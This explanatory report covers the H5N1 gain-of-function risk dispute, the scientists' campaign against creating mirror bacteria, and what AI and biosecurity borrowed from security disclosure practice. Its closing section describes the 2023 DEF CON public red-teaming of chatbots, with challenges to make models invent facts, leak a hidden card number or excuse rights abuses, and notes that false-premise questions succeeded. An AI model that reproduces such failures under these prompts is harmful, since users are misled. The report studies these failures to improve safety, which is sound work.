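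The Cambridge seminar took place early in this process. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, argued that a single laboratory doing this work for one year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of one of the H5N1 studies, argued that the world could not do without the research because it would show how well existing vaccines worked and whether governments should spend millions on stockpiling drugs or culling poultry. Lipsitch told Hebden afterwards that the work would be too dangerous even if the estimate were off by as much as a factor of 1,000. Hebden describes animated conversations in the foyer but doesn't report that anyone changed sides.

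### The risk arithmetic

Expected deaths per laboratory-year equal the yearly chance that an escape starts a pandemic, multiplied by the number of deaths the pandemic would cause. That chance is the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, multiplied by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took their infection rate from US records, which showed 4 accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Simple models of flu put the chance of uncontrolled spread between 5% and 60%. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. For the share of infected people who would die, they used a range from 1%, for a much weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the rate in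 known human cases of H5N1. Multiplied out, the inputs give:

- **Low:** 0.2% × 5% × (24% × 7 billion × 1%) = about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year
- **High:** 0.2% × 60% × (38% × 7 billion × 60%) = about 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year

The article gives a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. Its lowest figure for a pandemic's death toll, 2 million, is a mistake, because the inputs work out to about 17 million.

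In reply, Fouchier argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that averages for ordinary laboratories are a poor guide to the risk in one built for this work. The Rotterdam staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and had been vaccinated against H5N1. None of the four infections in the US records involved a virus, so Fouchier started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for the laboratory's extra precautions, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. For a laboratory of ten people, the result was less than one infection in a million years.

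Fouchier began his estimate of the chance of spread with the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the worker would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once every 33 billion years.

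| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that it spreads | 1 in 20 to 3 in 5 | below 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million-fold |
| Deaths if it happened | 17 million to 1.6 billion | no figure | unknown |

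The largest part of the gap comes from the chance of spread, and much less comes from the death toll. Fouchier called the assumed toll unrealistic but offered no alternative. Even with the worst toll of 1.6 billion, his probabilities give only about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch's margin of 1,000 is therefore far too small to cover the disagreement. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, together account for a factor of 100,000.

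Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed all three. They called the factor of 10 "arbitrary", and Fouchier himself had said that its size was unknown. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection. They also pointed out that a record of no viral infections does not show that the rate is tiny. By a standard statistical rule, zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below their own figure of 0.2%.

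Their best point was that safeguards can fail together. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material out of high containment believing it was harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Multiplying the risk reductions from each safeguard assumes that each works just as well when another has failed. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could reduce the average risk of spread by at most a factor of ten, even if it worked perfectly for the other nine.

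Fouchier's figure is therefore much too low to trust. But the critics' figure is also weakly supported, because it is based on four infections, none of them with a virus, in laboratories that mostly lacked Rotterdam's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high.

### What kept the sides apart

More years of experiments could not easily show who was right. Fouchier's best evidence was that a decade of similar flu studies had passed without a recorded infection. But at a rate of 0.2% a year, a laboratory would average 500 years between infections, so a decade without one in a handful of laboratories fits both estimates. The string theorists and geometers had settled their disagreement by recalculating, but nobody could do that here.

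Meetings did correct some misunderstandings. Michael Imperiale, a member of the biosecurity board, said in 2012 that it was news to him when Fouchier told a microbiology conference that the altered virus spread less readily than seasonal flu. But the correction also created distrust. Lipsitch and Inglesby recalled that Fouchier had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and suggested that the milder description was meant to make the experiments look safer.

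The two sides also judged the research's benefits against different alternatives. Smith compared the research with remaining ignorant about a virus that might start a pandemic at any time. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred roughly every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. There was also some evidence that the research was useful in practice. CDC flu specialists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding genetic changes there that the ferret studies had flagged. Such warnings could save many lives if they give a country even a few weeks' head start on a vaccine.

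The critics compared the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better surveillance. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not count the chance of unexpected discoveries in favour of the riskiest research, because other research can produce them too. They also doubted that the warnings worked, since existing methods had never identified a strain as risky before it caused a pandemic, as Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American.

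Their dispute over ferrets affects estimates of both the risk and the benefit of the experiments. If only a quarter of the altered viruses would be dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter as high, which is still very high on the critics' figures. But three out of four warnings based on those experiments would then point to the wrong strain. It is hard to argue both that we can learn little about people from ferret results and that those results are a good guide to the next human pandemic. Fouchier took a middle position, that researchers can use ferrets to learn how airborne spread works in general, as they use mice to study the immune system, provided that they check the results before applying them to humans. That is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim about early warning.

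Careers probably played some part. Fouchier disclosed a related patent and funding from NIH and the European Union for this work, and he stood to lose far more from a halt than an epidemiologist did. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes a comment on the "Vagueness and Costs of the Pause" that Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall sent the government in November 2014. Unlike the scientists who later turned against their own plans for mirror bacteria, the flu researchers had already done the experiments and built programmes around them. But they had also stopped voluntarily for a year, which people who care only about their careers seldom do. Even if career interests influenced which numbers people chose, those numbers could still be right.

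The main reason was probably that the two sides had no judge they both accepted. The board could only advise, and the virologists began and ended their own moratorium. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the risk assessment, as in peer review. Virologists could fairly answer that outsiders would not understand what happens inside a particular laboratory. Because the facts could not be established, the dispute became about whose judgement should count, and meetings had no power to decide that.

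### The rules that followed

The 2017 rules gave officials above the funding agency the decision on any experiment expected to produce an enhanced pathogen that was likely to spread widely and kill many people. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits "justified" the risks, but the rules set no numerical limit, so the dispute between Fouchier and his critics still had to be argued case by case.

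Epstein counts only four projects sent for review in seven years. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce the kind of pathogen the review covered. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the work. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked for reviews to be more open and for approval to come from a higher level.

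Covid-19 then brought in people who had never followed the flu debate. The dispute "was never resolved", according to *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, and the pandemic restarted it. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review.

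The two camps came closest to agreement in May 2024, when the White House announced rules that were broader and clearer than before, but narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that scientists who had warned against obstructing useful research, including the biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, were also largely optimistic. Many people on both sides could accept the procedure, even though neither camp had accepted the other's numbers.

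In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and called for a new policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was too broad. The government missed its deadline for the policy (Reason, 2025) and issued it on 20 July 2026.

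The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 rules. It bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or changing which species it infects, if that outcome could seriously harm society. The ban would almost certainly cover new experiments like those of 2011. A single independent body, with experts in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and ethics, is to review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not yet cover privately funded research, and it does not apply to most purely computational work.

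Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

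Lipsitch, who had asked for stricter controls for more than a decade, said the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In Huxiu's version of the report, Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports oversight but expects the policy's broad categories to hamper the response to outbreaks.

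In August, NIH (2026) published a less prominent proposal that bears more directly on the original argument. The draft rules would extend its accident reporting to cover natural pathogens as well as genetically engineered material. Laboratories would have to report every confirmed or potential infection among their staff, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. Better records could narrow the range of estimates for the chance of an infection, if someone also counts the laboratories and the hours worked. They would do less to narrow estimates of the chance that an infection spreads, which the two sides disagreed about most.

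## How did scientists who planned mirror bacteria come to oppose them?

The scientists who planned mirror bacteria changed their minds before anyone had made any, whereas the flu dispute began after the experiments. In 2019 leading synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, hoped to create mirror bacteria. By the end of 2024 some of them were asking everyone not to make them.

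Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same set, with right-handed units in its DNA and left-handed ones in its proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic cell in which all these molecules had the opposite form. Its own parts would work together normally, but other organisms might hardly detect it. Immune cells recognise an invader partly through receptors that fit its molecules, and a receptor that fits one form may not fit the other. The viruses and tiny predators that limit ordinary bacteria would have the same difficulty. A mirror bacterium might therefore be dangerous even if it were neither poisonous nor fast-growing, because little would stop it from multiplying.

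No mirror bacterium exists, and evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the ability to make one was probably at least ten years away. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. But nobody has tested a whole mirror cell, so they had to infer its behavior from that of its molecules.

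### A workshop without an immunologist

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article, reconstructs the change of mind from interviews with the people involved. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days at a conference centre in northern Virginia, thinking of ambitious, risky ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. By the end, mirror bacteria were a strong contender. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended.

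The scientists had good reasons to be excited. The body's enzymes cannot easily break down mirror molecules, so drugs made from them might last longer, and mirror bacteria might be used to make such drugs. Building a mirror cell would also test how well scientists understood cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that scientists who could make a mirror cell could make anything. That year a team including Adamala won grants of about $4 million to pursue the idea. The team's stated goal was to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

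Other scientists had already pointed out the danger. In 1992, chemists at Purdue University wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to make them should consider this first. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, reminded a later workshop that a 2010 *Wired* article had raised the lack of predators and diseases. Neither warning had much effect. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and infectious-disease specialist, told Ornes that the question seemed almost purely theoretical at the time.

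By 2019 mirror bacteria were less theoretical, but few people could see this because the progress was happening in separate fields. Chemists were building ever larger mirror molecules but did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not appreciate what the chemists could make. "We tend to be siloed," Glass said. The workshop also did not have "an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Glass thought he might have come closest, since he worked with disease-causing microbes, but he did not study how they infect their hosts.

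The ethicists in the room could not make up for this. They could ask whether a project was safe, but they would have needed an immunologist to notice that what makes a mirror drug last longer could also make a mirror bacterium hard to kill.

### Asking experts to find the mistake

A separate inquiry began at about the same time, unknown to the scientists at the workshop. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including work on mirror life.

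Esvelt had been in a similar position in 2013, when he pioneered a way to spread a genetic change through an entire wild population and almost immediately began arguing for limits on its use. Now, as he read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how bodies fight them, he became more worried. But he was not an expert in most of these subjects, so in February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described the problem to Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

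Relman could not find the mistake either. Back in California, he took the problem to leading ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping one of them would find it. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes.

Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak of the University of Chicago and a growing group of researchers, including Adamala. In late 2023 and early 2024 they asked specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The task suited people from different fields, because an immunologist could challenge the claims about immunity without knowing any ecology, and an ecologist could challenge the claims about predators. The worst outcome requires several natural defences to fail together, so one strong objection from any field might have been enough to dismiss it.

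Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, began with what looked like such an objection. Mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, so a mirror-image shape should not matter. Then he considered what happens before the body makes antibodies. Immune cells must first detect and take hold of a bacterium, using molecules that have their own handedness. If those cells failed to notice a mirror bacterium, the body might never start making antibodies.

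Glass changed his mind early in 2024, after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited him to go through the arguments on both sides. At first he thought the danger couldn't be real. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he said. He realised that much of his work over 20 years could contribute to a catastrophe. Adamala told Zadeh that her change was "very gradual", and told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first.

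In this exercise, people argued about an organism that nobody could examine, so it shouldn't be treated as an experiment. The people who signed the result were those the arguments had persuaded, so their number doesn't show how many of the specialists consulted remained unconvinced. The organisation that had first suggested the question also helped answer it, although the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for the work.

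The scientists who changed their minds are still the best evidence that the arguments against mirror bacteria were good. A biosecurity specialist loses little by opposing a dangerous experiment, but Adamala had a grant to work on mirror cells and Glass had spent two decades on the underlying technology, so both had reason to look hard for a flaw in the arguments.

### From private meetings to a public warning

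The group wrote up its findings in the second half of 2024 and told governments before the public. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. Relman briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency, and others in the defence community. Members of the group also met the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Glass said the scientists had also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, and research funders from Brazil. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

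They also warned colleagues privately. A few weeks before publication, Glass spoke on a video call to the security committee of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together synthetic biologists from universities, companies and government. Nobody on the call was allowed to repeat what he said. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, told Zadeh that she was "horrified" and had never before seen Glass really worried.

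The article appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors came from ten countries and included two Nobel laureates. Their fields ranged from synthetic biology and immunology to plant science, ecology and biosecurity. One author was Thomas Inglesby, who had spent years opposing the bird flu experiments. The authors wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first.

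Their central recommendation was that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to control some of the components it would need. They did not think engineered safeguards solved the problem, because a bacterium might evolve around a safeguard, somebody might deliberately remove it, or a laboratory might make a mistake. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem on Earth.

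The authors also said that most work with mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, and most research into synthetic cells should continue without new restrictions. This was scientifically sensible, and it also meant that most chemists and biologists could support the recommendation without giving up any of their own work.

Adamala and colleagues asked other experts to criticise the analysis, and some soon did. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that an immunologist named Perrin complained that it said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might help. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and one of the 38, replied that everyone had to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the world. His reply gave a reason for caution but did not address Perrin's question about the immune response.

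### Two years of meetings and statements

The authors had promised to organise discussions in 2025, and did so through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of them had co-founded. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Eleven of the 38 authors formed its advisory committee, and another, James Smith, leads the fund.

In February 2025, participants at a conference held 50 years after the original Asilomar meeting drew up a statement against creating mirror life. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, according to Zadeh. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference in June (ECOticias), and the University of Manchester held one in September.

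The dialogues fund also asked the US National Academies to run a workshop, which took place in Washington on 29 and 30 September. The organisers deliberately began with molecules and their uses and left most of the discussion of risk to the second day. They also asked speakers to distinguish "mirror biology", which covers work on molecules, from "mirror life", which means a self-replicating organism. Much of the quarrel between chemists and biosecurity specialists comes from conflating the two, so shared terms were useful even to people who disagreed about most other things.

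The workshop was not meant to produce a consensus, and it did not. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of its 26 presentations, lists points that individual speakers made. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Another thought it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk. Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and reconsider. The greatest improvement over the 2019 workshop was in who attended. Immunologists and environmental biologists helped to plan this one.

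UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General concluded in a brief that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". They called for clear red lines and better monitoring long before the technology exists. The World Health Organization published an explainer on the risks.

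By July there was also some agreement between American and Chinese groups. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for biosecurity groups, reported a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that nobody should ever create mirror bacteria. The British government had committed to work on the risk, including through international discussions.

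None of these statements can stop a laboratory. Funders have more power, and several American ones, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public funder, UKRI, did not go as far, but added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". Lentzos wants funders and academic publishers to enforce it, since scientists need both to have a career, but acknowledged that this would stop only legitimate work.

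Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that by early 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on direct attempts to make mirror life. Scientific bodies may have held back partly because the danger feels remote. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often start out thinking self-regulation will be enough. Many change their minds after working through scenarios in which synthetic biology spreads widely or countries seek new weapons.

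A policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has taken over part of the task of turning agreement into rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* names four co-chairs: Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration; Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council; Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament; and Chenli Liu, who runs a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They plan to recommend where to set limits and what governments and scientific institutions should do. The membership gives the group a wider reach than a panel of American biologists would have. The group is less independent of the original warning than it looks, because James and Liu were among the 38 authors and the dialogues fund provides the secretariat.

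Many of the scientists planned to meet again in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss red lines. In October *The Economist* called for restrictions before the technology exists, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. Some people who might need to know about mirror life still know little about it. At a large synthetic biology competition that Zadeh attended in Paris in October 2025, the chair of the only session on mirror life polled the audience. About a third had read about it extensively, but most had heard of it only briefly or not at all.

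### What the critics dispute

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argued that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and natural bacteria would compete for the rest. He ranked mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity.

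Many of the 38 authors had once expected mirror bacteria to starve outside a laboratory, Glass said. They changed their minds because some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could feed on them. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, accepts that mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly than natural ones. But a population grows whenever its members multiply faster than they die. Ellington argues mainly that mirror bacteria would multiply slowly, while Oehm argues that, with so few predators, they would die even more slowly. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium, and measuring them directly would require making one.

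Some of the disagreement about immunity is easier to test. Critics point out that certain sugars on the surface of cells exist in both forms and the immune system can recognise both. Researchers could expose immune cells to mirror molecules and see how the cells react, without making anything alive. Fady calls this "the next big thing scientists should be checking", and his think tank has drawn up a list of suitable experiments. The flu researchers and their critics had no comparable test. Results from mirror molecules could still be hard to interpret, because a reaction to one molecule would not prove that the body could clear an infection.

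Ellington also objects to acting so early, which he compares to banning the transistor because of cybercrime decades later. This is a weak argument for making mirror bacteria, because the transistor had enormous benefits, whereas mirror bacteria have few that scientists cannot get in other ways. If the benefits are that small, even a low chance of disaster is enough to justify not making them, so the conclusion would hold even if Ellington is right about the odds. The comparison is a much stronger argument against broad restrictions on the tools and molecules that might one day lead to mirror life, because some of those could be very useful.

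The most difficult case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for use as drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade. He says a mirror ribosome could produce useful molecules more efficiently than ordinary chemistry and is far from being a living organism. In *Nature* in September 2025, he warned against letting anxiety obscure what scientists don't know. He would prefer general guidelines for the health risks of all unnatural molecules and organisms to special rules for mirror ones.

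Adamala thinks the mirror ribosome is the natural place to stop because the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that making one would shorten his estimate of 10 to 30 years. So the two sides disagree about how much protection the later technical obstacles would provide. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell. Even Ellington told the National Academies workshop that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line, which suggests that people who doubt the catastrophe may still accept some limits.

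Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, objects instead that the "doomsday scenario" draws attention away from measurable biological threats and may make people less willing to listen to later warnings. Zadeh suggests that part of the disagreement is philosophical, since a major funder of the warning gives unusual weight to very unlikely disasters that could affect all future generations. That may explain why the funder looked into the question when others did not, but it has no bearing on whether the biology is right.

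### Why agreement was easier here

Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Few proposals to stop a line of research win such wide agreement, and this one had unusual advantages. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and the scientists who issued the warning don't believe that anyone is now trying to make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for digging. Scientists also had at least a decade to discuss the risks before anyone could make mirror bacteria.

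These advantages can't be the whole explanation, because most of them already existed in 1992 and 2010, when the warnings had little effect. Better technology made people take the later warning more seriously, but technology was also advancing in 2019, and the people closest to it responded by applying for grants. That changed when Esvelt and Relman took the question to the specialists who had been missing, and then to the scientists with the most to lose from the answer. They also asked for objections before support. Otherwise, the work would probably have continued for some years, although an immunologist might eventually have read one of the grant proposals and objected.

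The process has been less successful where people have something to lose. Researchers lose little today by giving up mirror bacteria, but scientists still disagree about whether to give up the mirror ribosome. If they did, Zhu would lose ten years of work and patients might lose a cheaper source of drugs.

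## What have AI and biology learned from computer security?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had to work out for themselves whom to tell first and when to publish. Computer-security researchers have a routine for this called coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it first, then tells the public after an agreed time. AI researchers have spent nearly a decade trying to adopt this routine, and biosecurity specialists have borrowed parts of it.

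The disclosure routine began as a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish the flaws they found and software makers who didn't want them to. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls it hard-won. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between, taking in reports, coordinating repairs among the affected companies, and publishing an advisory once the fix is out. Companies get time to repair a flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely.

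Many companies now invite reports of security flaws. Some run a disclosure programme, which protects people from prosecution when they report flaws, and others run a bug bounty, which also pays them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research that found bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend on finding the flaws itself. In the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the first step is a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can act on it.

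Security specialists also practise red teaming, in which people attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Sometimes a "blue team" defends the system at the same time.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which matches website names to the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a false site. It was in the system's design, not in any one product, so no company could fix it alone.

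Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, an internet pioneer, secretly gathered government staff and engineers from the main manufacturers on Microsoft's campus on 31 March. The meeting was arranged in such a hurry that some people boarded planes without knowing what the bug was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. Sophos, a security company, considered it an achievement that the two men got the big manufacturers to agree they had a problem.

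On 8 July 2008, more than 80 companies joined in releasing and promoting a fix for a flaw in DNS, according to *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008). Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed but planned to withhold the details until a conference talk on 6 August. The details leaked on 21 July. According to CircleID's timeline, attack code appeared two days later, and the first possible attacks came a few days after that.

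When Kaminsky finally gave the talk, he said that most Fortune 500 companies had protected their machines (Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008)). He also showed that attackers could use the flaw to get into email accounts and undermine the systems that secure online payments. He told MIT Technology Review (2008) that he was relieved nobody had publicly worked out all of this beforehand.

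The group had kept the flaw secret for 14 weeks before the announcement, but the details stayed secret for only 13 days afterwards. Once people knew which system had a serious flaw, they had good reason to look for it. The disclosure still achieved most of what Kaminsky wanted, because companies could install the fix before anyone published the details.

### What AI researchers set out to borrow

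In February 2017, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the resulting report, lists 36 participants. Seven worked for OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, and eleven belonged to FHI or CSER, counting one person in both groups. Others studied computer security, drones, autonomous weapons or law. Only one, Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction, came from a body concerned with biological risk, so the workshop did much more to connect AI with security than with biology.

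The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, after which small groups discussed threats and possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical, and the organisers used the votes to choose the report's focus. Some participants feared a vicious circle in which officials who did not understand AI would write bad rules, and researchers who feared such rules would avoid the subject of misuse.

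The report's 26 authors put most of their ideas forward as questions for research. They were firmest about red teaming, which participants thought clearly valuable. They also asked whether AI researchers should:

- report flaws in AI systems confidentially before publishing them, perhaps for a bounty
- assess the risks of some results before publication
- share the most dangerous capabilities only with trusted organisations
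- let people use a model through a central service without giving them a copy

Companies have since met some of these requests. Most leading developers now offer their strongest models through a central service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic red-team their own models, and an American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required such tests for the most advanced systems. Those three companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their safeguards. Confidential reporting has spread much more slowly.

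The record on publication is worse. Brundage and colleagues warned that companies should not use fears of misuse to justify secrecy that actually protects their competitive position. OpenAI does vet its researchers' papers, but a former employee told the publication Transformer that the reviewers mostly checked how a paper would look. The Brundage report also cited the debate over gain-of-function research as a model of healthy discussion. That debate was thorough, but AI researchers would need a better way to settle their own than biologists found.

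### Red teaming in public

Companies usually do their red teaming in private, so they choose the tests and judge the results. In August 2023 three groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, opened the process to the public at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House backed the event, and Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

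The organisers set 21 challenges, which they linked to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A participant might try to make a chatbot get a sum wrong, invent a law, reveal a hidden credit card number or call one group of people less valuable than another. Anyone who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these, and the graders accepted 2,702.

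Participants found it much easier to make the chatbots say something false than something vile. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of the submissions on faulty maths and 61% of those on invented geography, but only 20% of those meant to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. One well-known hacking trick failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a mistake worked far better. When someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore, although Qatar produces little iron.

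These percentages don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because people submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded. The results also can't show which company's model was safest. According to the organisers' later report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data don't identify the companies, and some supplied bare research models while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. None of the challenges covered biological weapons, and a public contest would be a poor way to test for that risk.

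The most useful finding was probably that people can cause these failures by accident, without the attacker that security researchers normally look for. Someone who chats naturally and mentions their own opinions may get the answer they want to hear instead of the true one.

### When one failure proves little

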